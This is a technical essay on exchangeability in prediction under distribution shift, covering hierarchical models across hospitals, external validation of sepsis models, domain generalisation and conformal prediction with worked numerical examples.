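The predictions for the first new unit are almost the same in all four rows. Those for the hundredth range from 0.49 to 0.98, and the differences come entirely from h and m. A single change in 100 units gives little evidence about h and almost none about m. If she had records of 50 changes, she could estimate how often they occur and what frequencies usually follow. But she would then be judging past and future changes exchangeable, and would give a lasting shift in how often they occur probability zero unless she also allowed for one.

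Some change-point models never forecast a change. In one that Berti and colleagues construct, the units are exchangeable up to a moment determined by the data, after which recent units can count for more in predictions. In a study of survival times, for example, that moment could come once a given number of deaths have occurred. Even so, at every stage all future units have the same predictive probability, so someone using the model has the same expectations for the next patient as for the thousandth.

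She could also start with exchangeability and abandon it when the data look wrong. Hill defends this practice. He thinks any good scientist plays with the data and forms new models along the way, and that the formal Bayesian analysis can begin after that. This seems sensible, and methods for detecting a change can help her decide when to switch. But to see that something is wrong, she needs data from after the change and must still have a record of the order of the units. Her new model will also need its own assumption about the future.

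### Markov exchangeability

Another way to give up full exchangeability is to let the probability of each unit's value depend on the value before it. Under Markov exchangeability, two sequences have the same probability if they start with the same value and have the same number of each kind of transition, such as from 0 to 1. Zaman (1984) credits the idea to de Finetti. For example, the sequences 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 both start with 0 and have one transition from 0 to 0, two from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0. The sequence 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 has the same number of ones but different transitions, so it can have a different probability.

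*De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) proves a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for Markov exchangeability. It applies to recurrent processes, which are certain to keep returning to their starting value. Such a process is Markov exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains, in which the probability of the next value depends only on the current one. A forecaster then has to learn a set of transition probabilities instead of one long-run frequency.

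The 50 zeros and 50 ones contain 49 transitions from 0 to 0, one from 0 to 1 and 49 from 1 to 1. With a uniform prior for each transition probability, the probability of a one after a one is 50/51, or 0.98, and the probability of a one after a zero is 2/52, or 0.04. If she took these as the true values, her probability of a one would be 0.98 for the next unit, 0.85 for the tenth and 0.66 for the hundredth. Her predictions now differ from one future unit to the next, and she forecasts that zeros will become more common again.

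That forecast depends on transition probabilities that never change. In a recurrent process, the values immediately after zeros form an exchangeable sequence, and so do the values immediately after ones. The original argument applies to each sequence, so a lasting change in a transition probability has prior probability zero.

The recurrence condition matters because a permanent change from zeros to ones violates it. Suppose someone is certain that a machine will produce exactly 50 zeros and then ones forever. Her beliefs are Markov exchangeable, since no other sequence has the same first value and the same number of each transition. But they are not a mixture of Markov chains, because in a Markov chain the probability that a one follows a zero doesn't depend on how many zeros came before. She can predict the lasting change only because she assumed exactly when it would happen.

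### Frequencies that drift

Many populations change gradually, and a common model for this lets the frequency move a little in each period. In the simplest form, a random walk, each period's frequency is the previous one plus a random step with an average of zero. A second form adds a constant drift, so the steps have a non-zero average.

Suppose the share of positives in six successive years is 10%, 13%, 14%, 16%, 20% and 20%, again with negligible sampling error. The five yearly changes are 3, 1, 2, 4 and 0 points, averaging 2. Under the random walk, the forecast is 20% for every future year, with growing uncertainty. With drift, it is 22% next year and 30% in five years. The standard error of the five-year forecast is about 5 points in both models, so their five-year forecasts differ by about two standard errors.

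None of the five past changes was negative, which gives some support to the model with drift. But to use their average as a forecast, she has to judge next year's change exchangeable with the earlier ones, so the units of her inference are now yearly changes instead of patients. Unless she adds an assumption about how trends end, she cannot foresee the end of this one, whether it ends because of a new treatment or because the model's own predictions change how doctors work.

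Probability theory allows all of these assumptions. Berti and colleagues base their approach on Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea's theorem that any rule giving a probability distribution for the next observation after every possible past defines exactly one joint distribution for the whole sequence. A forecaster can therefore coherently believe that a disease will become twice as common next January, but the coherence of her beliefs is not evidence that she is right.

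### Extrapolating a whole distribution

A classifier depends on many features, so forecasting a single frequency is usually not enough to prepare it for a later period. In 2015 Christoph Lampert proposed a way to forecast the entire distribution from samples taken in successive periods. His method represents each period's distribution as a point in a space of features, fits a regression from each point to the next, and applies it to the latest point to forecast the following period. This makes it possible to train a classifier for a period that has no data yet. Each training case for the regression is a pair of consecutive periods, so ten periods provide only nine cases, however many units each period contains.

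Extrapolating a change can make predictions worse even if the change continues, because it amplifies sampling error. Suppose a frequency changes by d in every period, and each period's estimate has a standard error of s. Predicting the next period with the latest estimate gives a mean squared error of s² + d². Extending a line through the last two estimates removes the d² but raises the s² to 5s², so it is better only if d is more than twice s. With 500 patients a year and a frequency near 20%, s is about 1.8 points, so the yearly change would have to exceed about 3.6 points. A line fitted to nine periods has a mean squared error of only 0.53s², but only if the change was steady throughout.

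Research on temporal domain generalisation sets a similar task for neural networks. Researchers train a network on labelled data from successive periods, then use it to make predictions for a later period that contributed no training data. Some methods try to predict how the network's parameters will change over time. A common artificial test rotates the data by a fixed angle from each period to the next.

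A simple version shows which classifiers do well on such a test. The units are spread evenly in all directions around a centre, and a straight line through the centre separates the two classes. The line turns 18 degrees from each period to the next. The first nine periods are for training, and the tenth is the target. The share of units a classifier gets wrong is the angle between its line and the true one, divided by 180 degrees, so an 18-degree error misclassifies 10% of the units. With perfect estimates from every training period, the error rates in the tenth are as follows.

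| Classifier | Rotation continues | Rotation stops | Rotation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single line for all nine periods together | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Line from the ninth period | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Line extrapolated to the tenth period | 0% | 10% | 20% |

Pooling all nine periods, which treats them as exchangeable, is the worst choice in every column. Extrapolation is perfect if the rotation continues, which is the only case covered by a test that always turns the data by the same angle. If the rotation stops or reverses, using the ninth period alone is better. The training data contain eight turns in the same direction and no example of the rotation stopping. Estimating how often such changes stop would require records of other populations that had been changing in a similar way, and a reason to think this one resembles them.

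## Treating populations themselves as exchangeable

A hospital that has never changed its treatment policy has no record of what follows such a change, but other hospitals may. To use their records, an analyst has to judge the hospitals themselves exchangeable, meaning that her joint probability for everything she might observe stays the same if the hospitals swap labels, each keeping its own patients. The same judgment can apply to countries or years. A new population is then one more unit, and the relevant sample size is the number of populations, so a million patients from five hospitals count as a sample of five for this purpose.

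### The two-level model

A hierarchical model applies de Finetti's theorem twice. Within hospital j, patients are exchangeable, so the hospital has a long-run frequency θⱼ, such as the rate at which a diagnostic model makes errors there. If the hospitals are also exchangeable and their number could grow without limit, the frequencies θ₁, θ₂, … behave like independent draws from one unknown distribution. Statisticians usually describe that distribution by a few parameters, such as its mean μ and standard deviation τ. The prediction for a new hospital is

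p(θ_new | data) = ∫∫ p(θ_new | μ, τ) p(μ, τ | data) dμ dτ

The first factor is the spread among hospitals, which no amount of data removes. The second is the remaining uncertainty about μ and τ, which shrinks as the number of hospitals grows.

In an earlier example, three people made different predictions for group B from the same data on group A because their priors linked the two groups differently. In a hierarchical model, τ determines the strength of that link. With records from fifty groups, the three people could estimate τ from how much frequencies usually differ between groups, and their predictions would nearly agree.

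### Five hospitals and a sixth

Suppose a diagnostic model has error rates of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16% at five hospitals, none of which supplied its training data. Assume that error rates are normally distributed across hospitals, and that each hospital has so many patients that sampling error is negligible. The mean is 12% and the standard deviation is 3.16 points. There are two 95% intervals to calculate:

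- For the mean of all such hospitals: 12 ± 2.776 × 3.16/√5, or 8.1 to 15.9%.
- For a sixth hospital: 12 ± 2.776 × 3.16 × √(1 + 1/5), or 2.4 to 21.6%.

The factor 2.776 comes from Student's t distribution and accounts for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only five values. A sixth hospital considering buying the model needs the wider interval. If more hospitals joined the study and the standard deviation stayed the same, the intervals would change as follows.

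| Hospitals | Interval for the mean | Interval for a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1 to 15.9% | 2.4 to 21.6% |
| 10 | 9.7 to 14.3% | 4.5 to 19.5% |
| 50 | 11.1 to 12.9% | 5.6 to 18.4% |
| Unlimited | 12% | 5.8 to 18.2% |

More patients from the same five hospitals would change neither interval. Someone who judged all patients exchangeable and pooled 1,000 from each hospital would calculate an interval of 11.1 to 12.9%. This interval is as narrow as the one for the mean of fifty hospitals, and four of the five observed rates lie outside it.

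The result depends on assuming a normal distribution, which gives a 1.3% probability to an impossible error rate below zero. If the log-odds of an error are normally distributed instead, the interval for the sixth hospital is 4.9 to 25.4%. Five values cannot show which assumption is better. Exchangeability alone implies only that the sixth hospital is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, ignoring ties, so the probability that its error rate is between 8 and 16% is two thirds.

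Sampling error also contributes to the differences between the five hospitals' error rates. With 1,000 patients per hospital, each rate has a standard error of about 1 point, which is small compared with the spread. With 100 patients per hospital, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so chance could account for all the differences.

Once the sixth hospital has its own data, the model combines them with the other hospitals' results, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose the hospital checks 100 cases and finds 20 errors. If we treat the spread among hospitals as known, the estimate is 15.4%, between the hospital's own 20% and the general 12%. With 200 errors in 1,000 cases, the estimate is 19.1%.

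### Schools that obviously differ

When Lindley and Adrian Smith presented a paper on such models in 1972, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne asked whether an exchangeable prior was realistic for schools. He objected that records show that schools differ widely and that pupils from different social and ethnic backgrounds get different test results.

Andrew Gelman replies that Kempthorne confused "exchangeable" with "identical". Exchangeable schools can differ by any amount. If their results are far apart, the estimate of τ will be large, and the model will hardly pull any school's estimate towards the average. Anyone who knows in advance how the schools differ can add that information to the model, for example by using earlier school records as a predictor.

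The reply is right about the word, but Kempthorne's worry still applies to anyone who leaves such predictors out. Suppose the shares of patients over 60 at the five hospitals are 20, 10, 30, 50 and 40%, in the same order as the error rates. A straight line fitted to the error rates rises by 0.16 percentage points for each extra percentage point of patients over 60. At a sixth hospital where 70% of patients are over 60, the line predicts an error rate of 18.4%, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 30%. A manager who ignored age would predict 12%, with an interval of 2 to 22%. Her interval is narrower, but it depends on the hospital being typical, and she knows it is not. The hospitals are now exchangeable only given their patients' ages, and the line has to hold beyond 50%, the highest share in the data.

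### How much performance varies between real hospitals

Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sold hundreds of US hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on another hospital system's patients in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, they found an AUC of 0.63, well below what earlier reports had suggested. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

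*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other external tests gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Differences in how common sepsis is cannot alone explain this range. Under label shift, the distribution of scores stays the same among patients with sepsis and among those without it, so the AUC does not change. The share of alerts that are correct would change, falling from 12% to about 6% if the odds of sepsis halved. Part of the range may arise because some testers evaluate each patient once, using the highest prediction during the stay, while others evaluate every prediction.

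Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a clear improvement, but performance still varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were false. The paper recommends that hospitals validate the model locally. If 0.82 and 0.92 are the lowest and highest of four results, someone who judges a fifth health system exchangeable with these four should assign a 40% probability to its AUC falling outside that range, including 20% to its falling below 0.82. The number of patients does not affect these probabilities.

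The problem extends to Epic's other products. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled external tests of five models, including ones for unplanned readmission and missed appointments, and found lower and more variable AUCs than Epic's own figures. For sepsis models in general, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* emphasizes prediction intervals over a single pooled AUC, for the same reason that the sixth hospital needs the wider interval. It also warns that good results on a hospital's own data may depend on patterns specific to that hospital.

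Even one hospital can contain several populations. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services within a single institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of this gap may reflect differences in patient numbers, since weak associations reach significance more easily in larger samples. But some routine markers of infection did not distinguish septic patients from others in certain services, and lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine. Scores with fixed rules lost accuracy where their variables became less informative, while machine-learning models were more stable.

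Ben Van Calster and colleagues have argued that no prediction model is ever permanently validated, and the two-level model supports their argument. A successful test at one hospital measures one θ precisely but provides little information about τ. Testing at many hospitals gives an estimate of τ, but if τ is large, a new hospital still has to check its own θ.

### Training on a sample of populations

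Training can also take the spread between populations into account. Machine-learning researchers use the term domain generalisation for training on several populations in order to do well on others that contributed no data. Gilles Blanchard and colleagues formulated this in 2011 as a problem about averages. Populations are independent draws from a distribution Q, and the aim is to find the predictor f that minimises

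E_{e∼Q}[R_e(f)]

where R_e(f) is the expected loss of f in population e. For someone who does not know Q, these populations are exchangeable.

The informal notes *Generalisation bounds for exchangeable data* address whether it is better to collect more data from each source or less data from more sources. In the hospital example, more sources are better. The standard error of the mean error rate is about 1.5 points with 5,000 patients from five hospitals, and about 0.6 with 5,000 from fifty. But with only 100 patients at each of the fifty, separating real differences between hospitals from sampling error would require a model that allows for both.

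A low average can hide very poor results in some populations. Training for the worst case, a method with its own difficulties, can sacrifice a lot to protect against a population that hardly ever occurs. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose something in between. They choose a probability α and look for the predictor with the smallest t such that

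P_{e∼Q}(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α

With α = 0.9, for example, the predictor's loss should be no more than t in 90% of populations. Suppose one model has the five error rates above, and another has an error rate of 13% everywhere. The first has the lower average, but if its error rates are normally distributed with the observed mean and spread, their 90% quantile is about 16%. The second model is therefore better at α = 0.9, and at any α above about 0.62.

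Since Q is unknown, the training algorithm calculates a predictor's loss in each training population and fits a smooth curve to the results. The curve extends beyond the largest observed loss, by an amount that depends on the smoothing rule, to allow for new populations where the loss is higher. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one, and their bound has two error terms. More cases from each population reduce the error in the loss, but only more populations reduce the error in α.

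They tested the method on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, treating each camera as a population. There were 243 cameras for training, 48 others for testing and 182 species to identify. The losses on the test cameras were as follows.

| Training | Average loss | Loss at the 90% quantile | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.26 |
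| α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

High values of α reduced the large losses, but α did not match the quantiles exactly. At the 25% quantile, training with α = 0.75 gave a lower loss (0.21) than training with α = 0.25 (0.46). The method also improved the average, which is surprising because it is aimed at bad cases. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few for a representative test, or that the test cameras were harder than the training ones, in which case the two sets were not exchangeable. On a set of molecules with tens of thousands of small groups, α = 0.99 cut the largest loss from 16.04 to 7.16 and left the average almost unchanged. On standard image collections with four or six populations each, the method's average accuracy was 64.1%, against 63.3% for ordinary training, but there were too few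 populations to compare the tails.

α is the probability of success only if the training and target populations are independent draws from the same Q. Eastwood and colleagues admit that this is rarely true, since hospitals share funders and suppliers. They propose drawing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data and then deploying the model in all US hospitals. The random draw would justify treating the chosen hospitals and the others as exchangeable, much as randomly permuting a data set makes it exchangeable. But a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of how widely the model will succeed. If a fixed model keeps its loss below some threshold in 90 of the 100 hospitals, a 95% interval for the share of all hospitals where it does so runs from about 84 to 96%. If the same 100 hospitals were also used to train the model, the true share is probably somewhat lower than 90%.

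### Parts of a population that vary separately

A hospital can differ from others in its patients, in how outcomes depend on patients' features, or in both. Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, work out when these two parts vary independently. They take an endless exchangeable sequence of pairs (X, Y) in one population and add a condition. Once we know the features X₁, …, Xₙ, the outcomes Y₁, …, Yₙ must be independent of the next unit's features Xₙ₊₁. The probability of the first N pairs then has the form

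∫∫ ∏ p(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) p(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

where the product runs over the N pairs, θ governs the features, ψ governs the outcomes given the features, and the two are independent. Guo and colleagues prove this for quantities with a finite number of values, and expect it to hold for continuous ones. In the multi-population version, each population has its own independent draw of θ and ψ.

The condition fits cases where X causes Y, such as symptoms that lead a doctor to a diagnosis, but it usually fails where Y causes X. Suppose the test is positive for 80% of diseased people and 30% of healthy ones, and a city's prevalence is equally likely to be 20% or 50%. A patient who tests positive has the disease with probability 0.61 if another patient from the same city also tested positive, and 0.57 if the other tested negative. The other patient's result matters because it is evidence of how common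 the disease is in that city, whereas it would make no difference if X caused Y.

This asymmetry lets researchers find the direction of causation from data on many populations, although they cannot find it from data on two quantities in a single population without further assumptions. But 0.61 and 0.57 are close together, so detecting the difference takes many populations. The algorithm that Guo and colleagues tested uses two units from each. In simulations with two quantities, its accuracy rose to 100% as the number of populations increased from 100 to 4,000. Guo and colleagues used 10,000 populations for three quantities and 100,000 for four. No study has data from 100,000 hospitals. The method also assumes that no unmeasured quantity affects the recorded ones. An algorithm that used more units per population might need fewer populations, and they name this as future work.

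The independence of θ and ψ limits prediction. If a new hospital sends the features of all its patients, we can learn its θ, but the features contain no information about its ψ. We have to predict ψ from its spread across other hospitals.

### Small random differences everywhere

Random-shift models make nearly the opposite assumption. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, imagine dividing all combinations of X and Y into many small regions and multiplying the probability of each by a random weight. Many minor influences, such as local referral habits, could have this effect. The distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X then both change, with no direction favoured in advance.

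A version of the central limit theorem follows. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, give it for the difference between the source average and the target average of any quantity f. The difference is approximately normal with mean zero and variance

(1/n_S + 1/n_T + δ²) Var(f)

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target units, and δ² measures the strength of the shift. If δ² is 0.01, then even unlimited data from the source leave as much uncertainty about the target as a sample of 100 target cases would. For an error rate near 12%, that is a standard error of about 3.2 points.

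The same δ² applies to every quantity, so one can estimate it from the features. If the averages of many features differ between two hospitals by more than sampling error would explain, the excess gives an estimate of δ², which determines the width of the interval for the unseen outcomes. Under Guo and colleagues' model, this inference would fail whenever the strength of the shift varies between populations, because a hospital's features would not indicate how far its ψ lies from the average. Testing which assumption is closer to the truth requires populations with known outcomes.

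Jin and Rothenhäusler ran such tests on three collections of data, taking pairs of sites and hiding the outcomes at one of them. They also allowed for a systematic shift in some features, which their method corrects by reweighting. In a project where 25 laboratories repeated the same experiments, intervals based on covariate shift alone missed the hidden results far too often, while the new intervals were reliable. For one hypothesis, the typical error of the estimate fell by up to 40%. The third collection, US census data, was harder. The task was to estimate the share of people in one state with incomes above $50,000 from another state's data. The new intervals did better than the old ones but were still too narrow for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee. So at least for income, the outcomes had shifted more than the method estimated from the features.

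The formula also helps in choosing between sources. Suppose 200 records come from a hospital with a δ² of 0.001 relative to the target, and 100,000 come from one with a δ² of 0.02. Adding 1/n to δ² gives 0.006 for the first and 0.02 for the second, so the 200 records are more useful. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) uses a model of this kind to decide which sources to collect from.

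Jeong and Rothenhäusler let some populations resemble the target more than others, which full exchangeability would not allow. They choose one weight for each source so that the weighted average of the sources' features matches the target's. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict incomes in other states, first on data from California and then with increasing amounts of data from Puerto Rico added. For Washington state, their method gave Puerto Rico a weight close to zero, while the added data made predictions worse under equal weights or importance weights for individual people. For Texas, a little data from Puerto Rico helped all three methods, but only theirs kept the benefit as the amount grew. Unlike most hierarchical models, their method needs no prior and no description of how the sources are related, but it needs features from the target.

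### When a new population does not belong with the old

People rarely choose study sites at random. Hospitals that take part in research may have better records or more staff than those that later buy the model. Bouyamourn (2025), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, considers cases where the researcher can name the direction in which study sites probably differ from other sites. He reanalyses an experiment in Tennessee schools, assuming it included too few schools with poor pupils, and a study of microcredit in Morocco, assuming it favoured villages with better markets. A hierarchical model fitted to such sites would describe their spread correctly but still make wrong predictions for a poor school. He proposes selecting sites with the expected difference in mind from the start, which helps only with differences that researchers have anticipated.

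Populations that look separate may also be related. If one company runs all five hospitals in the example, the interval of 2 to 22% may be right for a sixth hospital run by that company. For a hospital run by another company, the five hospitals together are closer to one observation than to five, and they contain no information about how much companies differ.

Time causes the same difficulty. The argument that exchangeable beliefs give a lasting change probability zero also applies to populations, so someone who judges past and future hospitals exchangeable has ruled out a lasting change in the distribution their error rates come from. Suppose all hospitals switch to a new records system next January, and the model's error rate rises by 10 points everywhere. The five rates become 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26%. Their standard deviation is still 3.16 points, but only two of them are inside the old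 interval for a new hospital. Nobody could have predicted the rise from last year's data, however many hospitals had contributed. Judging years exchangeable instead would allow for such jumps, but the five hospitals were all observed in the same year, so we can't use their data to estimate how much error rates vary between years.

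## Prediction sets when exchangeability fails

The interval for a sixth hospital depended on a choice between two distributions, and five hospitals are too few to determine which is right. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, avoids that choice. It turns any model's output into a set of possible outcomes. If the units are exchangeable, the probability that the set contains the true outcome, called its coverage, is at least the level the user chose.

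### A threshold from held-out errors

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train a model on one part of the data.
2. Apply it to n further units with known outcomes, and give each a score that is higher the worse the prediction was. A common choice is |Y − μ(X)|, where μ(X) is the model's prediction.
3. For coverage of 1 − α, multiply 1 − α by n + 1, round up to a whole number k, and let q be the kth smallest score.
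4. For a new unit, include every outcome whose score would be at most q. With the score above, this is the interval μ(X) ± q.

Suppose a hospital predicts how many days its patients will stay, has 99 held-out patients and wants 90% coverage. Then k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3.5 days and the model predicts a stay of 6 days for a new patient, her interval is 2.5 to 9.5 days.

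The model is a fixed function after training, so if the 99 patients and the new one are exchangeable, their 100 scores are too. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th, ignoring ties. Her stay lies inside the interval if the rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result that coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

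This argument needs no prior and no assumption that the model is accurate, though a bad model will have large errors and therefore wide intervals. It also needs exchangeability only for the n + 1 units involved, not for an unlimited sequence. The resulting set has a known error rate, but the method doesn't give probabilities for the individual outcomes in it.

Setting units aside leaves fewer for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this by adding the new unit to the training data and retraining the model for each outcome it might have. This takes far more computation, and the training algorithm must not depend on the order of the units.

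### Coverage for particular people and groups

The 90% coverage is an average over possible held-out samples as well as over new patients. If the patients are independent draws from one population, the true coverage of a threshold based on 99 held-out patients has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A hospital with an unlucky sample could therefore have 85% coverage for as long as it keeps that threshold. With 999 held-out patients, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

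Coverage can also be very uneven between groups. Suppose 90% of patients are under 80. If the intervals have 95% coverage for them and only 45% for older patients, overall coverage is still 90%. The hospital can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for each age group, which requires exchangeability only within groups. It can't calculate one for each individual, because hardly any two patients share all their features and there would usually be no other scores to rank a patient's score against.

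Groups can also be defined by the outcome. The set then includes a class y if the new unit's score for y is not too high compared with the scores of held-out units that belong to y. This needs exchangeability in X given Y, so coverage holds for every class under label shift, even if nobody knows the new class shares.

Coverage within each class is less useful to a doctor than it may seem. The earlier test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If we require 75% coverage in each class and have plenty of held-out data, the set is "disease" after a positive result and "healthy" after a negative one. Coverage is then 80% among diseased people and 90% among healthy people at any prevalence. But at a prevalence of 5%, only 30% of the people who receive the set "disease" are ill.

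For the coverage guarantee to extend to a patient at a hospital that contributed no data, the hospitals themselves must be exchangeable. One can then draw one patient at random from each of n hospitals and rank the new patient's score among theirs. The threshold is the kth smallest of the n scores, where k is 0.9(n + 1) rounded up for 90% coverage. With eight hospitals, k is 9, but there are only eight scores. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) defines the threshold as infinite in such cases, so the set contains every possible outcome. A finite threshold therefore requires at least nine hospitals for 90% coverage and nineteen for 95%. With one, the five hospitals in the earlier example could guarantee at most 5/6, or 83%, coverage, however many patients they had.

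### Weights for a known covariate shift

When the target population differs from the source, the new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank. Tibshirani and colleagues show how to correct for this under covariate shift if the importance weights w(x) are known. For a new unit with features x, held-out unit i gets the share

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x))

and the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an infinite score. The threshold q is the smallest value at which the scores up to q have a total share of at least 1 − α.

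Each pair's share is the probability that it belongs to the new unit, for someone who knows all n + 1 pairs of features and outcomes but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, every pair is equally likely to be the new one, but under covariate shift the probability is proportional to the pair's weight, because a pair with a weight of 25 is 25 times as common in the target as in the source.

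Suppose again that 2% of source patients and half of target patients are over 80. The model's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 4 days for younger patients and between 0 and 8 days for older ones. With plenty of held-out patients, the unweighted threshold is 3.6 days. It covers 91% of younger patients but only 45% of older ones, so coverage in the target population is 68%. The weighted threshold is 6.4 days. It covers all the younger patients but still only 80% of the older ones, which brings overall coverage back to 90%.

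Poor overlap between the populations can make prediction intervals unbounded. If the new unit's weight is more than a ninth of the held-out units' total weight, the infinite score receives over 10% of the combined weight, and a 90% interval has no limits.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data with known weights, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% coverage target. Average coverage was 90.2% without the shift, 82.2% with it, and 90.8% after weighting. Weighting made coverage vary more between trials because it reduces the effective sample size. The test shows that the formula works with the right weights, but users normally have to estimate them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas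 with the corresponding method for label shift, which weights units by class.

The underlying condition is weighted exchangeability. A sequence has this property if its joint probability, or density, can be written as

f(z₁, …, zₙ) = λ₁(z₁) × … × λₙ(zₙ) × g(z₁, …, zₙ)

where each λᵢ is a known weight function for unit i and g stays the same under every permutation. Covariate shift is the case where λ is 1 for all source units and w for the new one.

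*De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) examines when a weighted exchangeable sequence has a weighted version of de Finetti's representation. In this version, the units are independent given one unknown distribution, and each follows that distribution reweighted by its own λᵢ. Sequences with this representation are always weighted exchangeable, but the converse holds only for some sequences of weights. For those weights, a version of the law of large numbers also holds.

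The converse can fail, as an infinite row of boxes shows. Exactly one box contains a prize, the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. If the weight λᵢ is 1/2ⁱ when box i contains the prize and 1 when it is empty, dividing the probability of each prize position by the weights always gives the same value, so the sequence is weighted exchangeable. But finding the prize in one box rules it out in all the others, which cannot happen in a mixture of independent sequences. Ordinary exchangeability allows this only for a finite number of boxes, as in the earlier example with two. It can happen with infinitely many boxes here because the weights shrink so quickly that later boxes add almost no information.

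### How much coverage an unknown shift can cost

The loss of coverage can be bounded even when the weights are unknown. Suppose all the held-out units come from the source population and the new one from the target. For any fixed threshold q, "the score is at most q" is an event, so its probability differs between the two populations by at most their total variation distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows that this bound still holds after averaging over the possible thresholds. A distance of 0.05 therefore reduces 90% coverage to no less than 85%, whatever the kind of shift.

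This argument depends only on the scores, so one can use the distance between the two score distributions, which is never larger than the distance between the populations and is often much smaller. In the example of hospital stays, the distance between the populations' age-group distributions is 0.48, so the guaranteed coverage is only 42%. The distance between the score distributions is 0.24, which raises the guarantee to 66%, close to the true coverage of 68%. However, calculating the distance between the score distributions requires outcomes from the target population.

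Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, extend the bound to data in which every unit may have a different distribution. The user gives each held-out unit a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, and the new unit has weight 1. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates the rule for the threshold, which is the smallest q at which the scores up to q have at least 1 − α of the total weight. Let Z be the whole sequence, including the new unit, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with unit i and the new unit swapped. The loss of coverage is then at most

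Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where d is total variation distance. The bound is zero if the units are exchangeable, so unnecessary weights of this kind do not reduce coverage. Incorrect importance weights can, even when there has been no shift at all.

If the units are independent, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of unit i and the new unit. The factor of two arises because a swap moves two units, and it makes the bound looser than necessary in the simple case above.

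Suppose a hospital has one held-out patient for each of the past 365 days, and the distance between a past patient's distribution and today's grows by 0.001 for each day further back. A patient from k days ago gets the weight ρᵏ. The results below are for a 90% target.

| ρ | Largest possible loss of coverage | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 36.5 points | 365 |
| 0.98 | 9.8 points | 99 |
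| 0.95 | 3.8 points | 39 |
| 0.90 | 1.8 points | 19 |

Discounting old patients improves the guarantee but leaves fewer patients to set the threshold. At ρ = 0.90, the past patients together have slightly less than 90% of the total weight, so the interval is infinite. The hospital also has to guess the rate of drift, because the formula does not estimate it.

Barber and colleagues tried weighted conformal prediction on records of electricity use in Australia. Its coverage stayed close to the 90% target, while the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below it for a long stretch.

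Local exchangeability formalizes the assumption that nearby days are similar. *Local Exchangeability* (Campbell, Syed and colleagues, 2019) assigns a number d(t, t′) between 0 and 1 to every pair of times. Observations are locally exchangeable if moving some of them to other times changes their joint distribution, in total variation distance, by at most the sum of d between each moved observation's old and new times. This is full exchangeability when d is always 0, and partial exchangeability when d is 0 within groups and 1 between them.

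Campbell and colleagues prove a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem that applies when every time has infinitely many others close to it. Each time t has its own unknown distribution Gₜ, and the observations are independent given all of these distributions. For any event, the probabilities under Gₜ and Gₜ′ differ by at most d(t, t′) on average. Combined with the coverage bound, this means that the table above also holds for patients who are not independent, if their records are locally exchangeable and d grows by 0.001 a day, since swapping two patients changes the joint distribution by at most 2d.

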